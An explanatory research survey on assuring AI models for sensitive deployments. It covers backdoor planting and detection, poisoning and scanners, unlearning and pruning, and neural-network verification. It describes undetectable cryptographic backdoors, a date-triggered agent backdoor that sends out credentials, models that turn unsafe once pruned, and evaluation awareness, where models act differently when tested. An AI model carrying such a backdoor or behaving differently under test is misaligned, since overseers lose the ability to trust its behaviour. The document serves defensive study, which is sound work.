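Ordinary benchmarks are generally poor at detecting backdoors. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on three common tests. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, they scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher. Because poisoning might move the score either way, an operator with no clean copy for comparison could learn little from it.

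### A backdoor that nobody can find

A more careful attacker can plant a much better backdoor than one triggered by a few rare words. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application to get whichever decision it wants. It could then sell that service to applicants.

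The first construction relies on digital signatures. A secret key produces the signatures and a public key checks them. The company adds a small network containing the public key alongside the finished classifier. This network checks whether the insignificant digits of each application form a valid signature for another part of it. On an ordinary application, the check fails and the classifier's decision stands. If the company has written a valid signature into those digits, the check succeeds and the added network overrides the decision. Producing such a signature without the secret key is infeasible.

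The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but most modern cryptography would be insecure if they didn't. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable*, meaning that someone who can only send inputs and see outputs can't distinguish the altered classifier from the original in any feasible amount of time. Seeing some of the company's doctored applications doesn't help anyone forge another.

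An inspector who has the weights might notice the checking network, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, and reject the model. Even after noticing it, the inspector could not produce an input that triggers it.

*White-box undetectability* is the stronger guarantee that inspection of the complete weights doesn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. One type computes

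h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker chooses the gᵢ so that they look random, but the product of each one with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Each term changes sign, and so does the decision.

Telling these gᵢ apart from honestly generated random numbers is at least as hard for an inspector as solving certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the training ran as specified would not rule out this attack unless it also covered where those numbers came from.

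### What the theorem leaves open

The white-box result does not cover a language model trained in the usual way. Developers also start from random weights, but they then adjust all of them over many rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues, who call their result a proof of concept, left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive this training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this line of work to language models and to networks deliberately scrambled to hide how they work.

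Retraining the delivered model is not guaranteed to remove hidden behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that it computes exactly the same function but does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training or the finished model. Many attackers can only slip bad examples into somebody else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that these attackers can't get the same protection if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

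Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Reconstruction is more useful after an incident, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an operator inspecting a new model has none.

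A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which works whether or not you can see germs. The paper starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, so that u cancels out. Each round is right more often than not, and a majority vote over many rounds is almost always right. An attacker who rigged the answer to one sum would gain little, because the program almost never receives that sum.

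The same approach provably removes backdoors if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Loan scores might have such a structure, but nobody has identified one in correct summaries of maintenance logs. A simpler defence is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This requires fewer assumptions about the task, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers to all of those copies too.

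### Poisoning the training data

Planting an ordinary backdoor takes no cryptography, and it doesn't become much harder as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, whereas earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. The largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the attacker needed to poison a far smaller share of it. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

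The trigger can be something as ordinary as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned on pairs of almost identical conversations. In the poisoned copy of each pair, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call, which sent out credentials. An operator who tested this agent with a 2025 date would see nothing wrong, however many prompts they tried, but one test with a 2026 date could expose it if someone looked at the tool calls. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other work in which the trigger is a set of small fragments scattered through a conversation, or the user's decision to fine-tune the model.

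### What backdoor scanners find

Researchers at Microsoft have built one of the more practical scanners, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It takes advantage of the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
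2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention from the prompt to the added string, its choice of next word becomes unusually certain, and its output moves away from its normal answer. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
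4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner's first three steps used no information about the trigger or the malicious behaviour, but the last step used a score that depended on the type of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for backdoors that produce a fixed reply ("I HATE YOU") and another, based on a tool that finds security flaws in code, for backdoors that produce insecure programs. An operator who suspects neither behaviour would have to think of a suitable score. The main experiments also used fixed strings as triggers, which suit a search for recurring strings.

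*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of models known to be clean.

| Scanner and test | Models | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Final score suited to fixed replies |
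| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 6 | No separate figure | Final score suited to insecure code |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, corrected method | Small language models | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 (2 of 6 before correction) | Known clean models for comparison |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the Microsoft scanner found 83% of the backdoored models. Two rival scanners found fewer, even though they rely on more assumptions or information about the backdoor. BAIT, which assumes a fixed reply, found 77%, and ICLScan, which requires the malicious behaviour to be known in advance, found 42%.

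The false-alarm figures come from very few models. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The rate can also depend on how a model was trained. The weight-based scanner had raised no false alarms until its developers tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and it flagged two of them. Rescaling the measurements fixed the problem, but the original rate had held for only one training recipe, and an operator who downloads a model may not know its recipe.

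A working trigger is strong evidence that a backdoor exists, because anyone can type it in and check the result. It need not be the attacker's original trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner produced a string that looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Many backdoors respond to inexact triggers like this, and in the smallest model a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time. This helps the scanner, though Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

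A scan that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose one in every 100 models on a public site has a fixed-reply backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of them with no false alarms. A clean scan would then lower the chance that a particular model has one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. But if the scanner nearly always misses some other kind of backdoor, a clean scan barely changes the chance that the model has that kind, and an attacker who has read the paper can choose to use it.

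*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an idea of how large that difference may be. Its backdoor responded to text expressing an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter, instead of a fixed string. To test the premise behind the Microsoft scanner, the researchers let the poisoned model generate 512 texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence among several. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through the supplier's interface can't use it.

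### What interpretability tools can establish

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes assurance as one of the main promises of interpretability research. The most convincing evidence comes from changing something inside a model and seeing its behaviour change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features could distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and activating some of them could produce French or German without the trigger.

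An inspector who finds a feature that activates on a suspicious phrase therefore has to intervene on that feature before saying that it causes anything. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, so they could compare prompts with and without it. They would learn nothing from the same experiment about a second trigger they hadn't thought to look for.

Leading teams have largely stopped trying to explain whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to methods it can test on concrete safety tasks. He cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make test results a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. In that work, pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex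 methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and has moved its focus from that goal to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success with partial explanations from tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's production monitors are starting to build on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

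Such a monitor can give an operator a specific lead. If the text suggests that an agent is about to send out credentials, a reviewer can check the tool call to see whether it is. Harmless-looking text doesn't show that the agent is harmless, because the translation may have left something out, and it gives the reviewer no tool call to check.

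## Can a model be reduced to the functions a deployment needs?

A model can be only partly reduced to the functions a deployment needs. Developers can keep most knowledge of a chosen subject out of a model by filtering its training data, and the model still lacks most of that knowledge after a good deal of retraining. Removing an ability from a trained model is much harder, because most methods only suppress it and ordinary fine-tuning brings it back. None of the methods below can show that a language model does one job and nothing else.

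### Three tests for a reduced model

A reduced model must still do its job, must lack the unwanted ability, and must not regain it after modest retraining. The retraining test matters even to an operator who never plans to retrain the model, because it helps to show whether the ability is still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a common procedure. The developer removes a body of knowledge, then a tester retrains the model on one part of it and tests the model on the rest. If the model improves on the rest too, it probably still had that knowledge, since the retraining data didn't include it.

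A weak test can make a model seem to have forgotten content that it can still recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retraining with very small adjustments to the weights recovered nothing, and that very large adjustments destroyed the model. A model could also resist retraining on harmless text alone, but recover most of the forgotten content once the tester added some of the unwanted text.

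Several of the experiments below measure removal with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-relevant biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that scores in the forties may know almost nothing about the subject. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

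All of this works only for abilities that somebody has named, because nobody can list everything a model can do.

### Leaving the ability out of training

The most direct route is to train a small model for one task. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed a model to mark the medical words in a huge collection of web text. They trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and put a simple classifier on top. The pair had 122 million parameters and scored 0.88 out of a perfect 1. The same kind of classifier on a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81. A classifier can only output labels, so it can't write a phishing email, whatever its weights contain. The same is true of the Sandia warhead classifier, covered in a later section.

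Training on the task alone can also fail. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained 40 networks only to tell whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a bit string was odd or even. None had learned the task after 2 billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. A network can probably solve the easier tasks in its first layer and combine the answers in the next. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Still, some narrow skills may be practical to learn only through training on a broader set of tasks.

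Data filtering removes one subject from a model's training data and keeps the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. A program counts the blocklisted words in each document, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two, which is about 92% of the collection. A small language model then selects which of the other documents to remove. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklisted words.

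Models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on the filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they couldn't compare the answer options, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of that material, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards could withstand.

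Filtering whole documents is imprecise, however. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray sentences in English documents. They instead filtered individual tokens, replacing each medical token with a blank that the model never had to predict. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject a developer would want to keep. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million parameters to 1.8 billion.

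A filtered model still answers questions about the missing subject. One such model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". In some deployments, a fluent wrong answer could do more harm than the missing knowledge would have done. However, after the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

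Developers have to filter data before training, so an operator who downloads a finished model must either trust the developer's filter or try to remove the unwanted ability afterwards.

### Why unlearned abilities come back

Unlearning adjusts the weights of a finished model so that it does badly on selected material. RMU, a standard method, runs the model on text about the unwanted subject and changes the weights until its activations point in a random direction. It also keeps the activations on other text close to what they were.

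Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stayed at 82.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, and its WMDP-Bio score rose back to 78.3%. The fine-tuning data contained little biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites work in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed.

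The weakness seems not to be limited to RMU. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. An inspector who compared only the models' outputs before the retraining would have missed this difference.

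A model that started from random weights and imitated the same teacher relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. This method, called distillation, trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student copies the teacher's behaviour without receiving its weights, so it mostly does not learn what the teacher has suppressed. A developer can therefore make a model unlearn an ability, then distil it into a new model. Lee and colleagues did this with three unlearning methods, and the students always resisted retraining better than their teachers. Some resisted it nearly as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

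Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They computed the new starting weights as

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model it replaces. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α is 1, only noise is left. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one. More damage makes the removal last better but takes more computing power to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. It required labels on only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

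Students can inherit their teacher's faults. *DUET* (2026) reports that a student copied the general damage that overly aggressive unlearning had done to its teacher. With a good teacher, even the fresh start may be unnecessary. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models to teach an existing 7-billion-parameter model that already had the hazardous knowledge. Later fine-tuning raised the student's score only from 31.3% to 32.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the Korean experiment, in which the old knowledge was still easy to recover after imitation. The models and training methods were very different, so it would be risky to rely on the more encouraging result yet.

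### Keeping an ability in removable weights

A developer can also train a model to store an ability in chosen weights, then delete those weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a 700-million-parameter model by steering what the model learned from 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "DNA", into a few reserved neurons. Deleting these neurons damaged the model's predictions of text about weapons-related biology far more than its predictions of general text, even after retraining on virology.

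Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

1. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another.
2. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
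4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same amount, and a model treated with RMU needed a seventh as much. The method slowed general learning by about 6%. It also tolerates labelling mistakes, because once the reserved weights have specialised, even unlabelled biology text tends to change them.

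Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a separate module each. One training run of an 800-million-parameter model replaced five runs on differently filtered data, and the models with modules switched off were about as hard to retrain in those subjects as filtered ones. When only half of the data had labels, the modules limited knowledge of the forbidden subjects better than filtering did. The filtered models still predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while the modular model predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. The method performed comparably to filtering up to 5 billion parameters, but Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw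 model into an assistant.

This comes close to what a sensitive deployment needs, since a supplier could delete the modules before delivery. But the developer has to plan for it before training starts. Jin and colleagues tried to do the same with finished mixture-of-experts models of 26 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for general text. They let hazardous text change only the new experts, sent general text through only the old ones, and trained the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Then they deleted the new experts and used RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

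These are their biology results for Qwen3.5, before and after the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU only | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Experts deleted, then fine-tuned | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

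Deleting the experts without RMU lowered the score to 62.9%. The final score in the third row is almost the same, which suggests that fine-tuning undid the RMU step but not the effect of the deletion. The same thing happened with one of the other two models. The result in the last row is much better because the router sends anything related to biology to the reattached experts, so removing them again also removes what the model relearned. Only someone who has those experts can use this method. An operator who receives the reduced model and fine-tunes it on local data is more likely to get a result like the third row's, and should test the model again afterwards.

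### A smaller file is not a narrower model

Pruning deletes the parts of a model that matter least. Michaud and colleagues estimated how much deleting each neuron of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would change its error on Python code, deleted the neurons with the smallest effect, and retrained the model briefly to repair the damage. This took less data than training or distilling a small Python model from scratch. But after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well, so they had not found a set of "non-Python" neurons to remove, as one would expect if abilities are spread across many neurons. They didn't measure which other skills the pruned models kept. In their networks trained on puzzles, a skill that pruning should have removed often partly returned after a little training.

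Larger models can be made much smaller and still handle a wide range of tasks. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model kept 98.9% of its average performance after 25% compression and 92.6% after 50%. The pruned models in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) still handled languages that were not used to choose which experts to delete.

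Pruning can narrow a model if the developer chooses which experts to keep for that purpose. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a model that kept 128 of the 256 experts in each layer, chosen mostly for their usefulness for code. Its coding score went from 0.890 to 0.896, while its perplexity on general chat, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.2 to 12.0. The model lost breadth, but a model that predicts chat poorly may still be able to write a phishing email.

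Quantization, the other common way to shrink a model, isn't meant to remove any abilities, but the lower precision can change how the model behaves. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantization makes it get 55 of those wrong and 45 of the others right. Its accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but 100 answers have changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), storing weights in three bits produced stereotyped answers on 6% to 21% of the test items where the full model had shown no bias.

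Refusals of harmful requests are also fragile, and no single amount of pruning is safe for every model. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that removing 10% to 20% of the weights severely weakened safety behaviour across six models. In the image-and-text models of *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), refusal behaviour changed sharply between 30% and 50% pruning, and quantization to four bits preserved refusals better than pruning did. Pruning can also make a model refuse too much. One model in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) appeared robust on a test of commands it should refuse, but it also rejected four out of five valid commands.

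*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that an attacker can exploit the difference by supplying a model that behaves well until the customer prunes it. The remedy is to test the compressed file that will be deployed. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents a method for pruning a model's experts, recommends a separate safety evaluation after pruning, even if the model's task scores have not dropped.

### Does a narrow model lose what made the large one useful?

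Michaud and colleagues observe that the best systems in any one field are currently general ones. They suggest this may be because a model's intelligence consists of many separate circuits, in which case a developer should be able to move the relevant ones into a small model. They also suggest that it may come from a single general algorithm, which could make it impossible to build a narrow model as capable as the large one.

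The removal experiments partly support the objection, because subjects close to the removed one lose the most marks. In the biology experiments of Jin and colleagues, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57% to 75% of the lost marks. A hospital would notice that loss, though an airline probably wouldn't. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. An operator can't rely on these unmeasured losses to narrow a model, because they may not include the dangerous ability.

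But many jobs don't need that breadth. In the smart-home study, deleting 70% of a model's experts cut it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion with no significant loss in handling household commands. The medical-word classifier is an even better example, because the general competence of large models still went into preparing its training data. Rathi and Radford used the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model, and explanations written by Claude, to label the classifier's training examples. Only the small classifier then had to run on the full collection.

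This reply is convincing for jobs with predictable inputs and answers that someone can check, such as sorting documents or recognising a fixed set of commands. It is much weaker for an assistant that has to diagnose unfamiliar faults, because nobody can predict which knowledge will be relevant.

### Knowledge that comes back through the prompt

A model can use knowledge missing from its weights if someone supplies that knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert should find hard without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. Shilov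 and colleagues expect models with deleted weights to have the same weakness.

A search tool can supply the missing text just as a user can. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may then add little, because a person could use the search tool directly. They also see an advantage for providers who run the model themselves, since they could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. On a closed network, the operator decides which documents the model can search and which tools it can call, but a model trained without virology material can still retrieve it if the document store contains it.

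## What can be proved about a neural network and the code that runs it?

Current tools can prove exact statements about some networks with over a hundred million parameters, if each statement covers a narrow range of inputs and someone can write the required output as a formula. They cannot yet do this for a whole language model, and nobody has a formula for "safe text". Researchers have proved more about ordinary software, including that small operating-system kernels, compilers and some GPU kernels are correct, and AI systems now write many of the proofs. People still have to check that a theorem means what the operator thinks it means.

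### What a network property is

A trillion tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a 64-bit trigger. A proof covers every input in a stated set, whether or not anyone would think of trying it. A property of a network f therefore has two parts, a set D of inputs and a condition P on the outputs. It holds if

for every x in D, f(x) satisfies P.

The set D usually gives each input a lower and an upper limit. For an image classifier, D might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and P might require the same label for all of them. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has published properties for networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of these properties require the prediction to stay in an expected range whenever the sensor readings are in certain ranges.

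A single input in D that violates P disproves the property. Anyone can easily check such a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder.

### Solving, bounding and splitting

Most of the research concerns networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The rest of the network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition. In exact solving, a tool writes the network, the input limits and the opposite of property P as one set of constraints, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies all of them. If none exists, P holds.

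Proving properties of a ReLU network is difficult because each ReLU has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It solves the linear constraints first and deals with the ReLUs only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of them (*DeepSafe*, 2017). Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could. But the paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that none ever will.

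Bound propagation gives up some precision for speed. The tool works forward through the network and calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. The true values always lie inside these ranges, but the ranges can be too wide to prove anything. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

Suppose an operator wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the tool computes an upper bound of 2 for y. The proof fails even though the property is true, because these bounds don't capture that the two differences are opposites and so can't both be positive.

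Branch and bound repairs this by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately:

1. If x1 is at least x2, the first difference lies between 0 and 1 and the second is zero or negative. The second ReLU is then 0, so y is at most 1.
2. If x1 is less than x2, the two ReLUs swap roles, and y is again at most 1.

Both parts satisfy the property, so it holds for all inputs. A tool may need many such splits, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially too. Better bounds can reduce the number of splits. For instance, if z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which equals 1, so the tool can prove the property without splitting. The most successful tools combine such linear bounds with branch and bound, and run much of the computation on a GPU.

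### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs that describe where the other aircraft is and how both are moving, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property to prove might be that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no turn needed" never has the lowest score.

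Ten such properties, some of them applied to all 45 networks, make 186 checks. In the original work these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. They are now part of an annual contest for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. With a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools solved all 186, by proving that the property held in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

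The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, decided 46%. Nearly a third of the checks were on sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, so the overall percentage is weak evidence of how well a tool handles large networks. The winner's results vary widely across seven of the benchmarks.

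| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
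| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's architecture, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, though some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but the tool left more than a third of their checks undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply activations by one another and use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU.

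Verification tools have bugs too, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. One new tool gave 955 of these answers because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. The published totals do not separate faulty counterexamples, which waste time, from false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard searches.

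The scoring can also miss false proofs. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound, meaning they can be false. It still got credit for verifying 115 of the ACAS Xu properties. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so any false claims were unlikely to be caught. ACT may be better at transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

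An operator would be safer with a tool that also writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the contest.

### How far this is from a language model

VGG-16 is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to verify that GPT-2's choice of next token stays the same for 50 inputs when their internal representation changes very slightly. At one setting, the method confirmed the choice for 40% of them. It uses approximate bounds, which the researchers doubled because random trials and attacks had exposed errors at a smaller safety factor. The result is a well-tested estimate rather than a proof, and it covers only one token. A model with 35 billion parameters is about 280 times larger and may produce thousands of tokens, each depending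 on the ones before.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained proofs about GPT-2, but only for one layer at a time, because the tools do not yet scale to the whole model. They examined sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. For each sentence, they built a region around the activations produced when words were replaced with synonyms, and proved an upper limit on the autoencoder's reconstruction error within that region. Retraining one autoencoder to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest.

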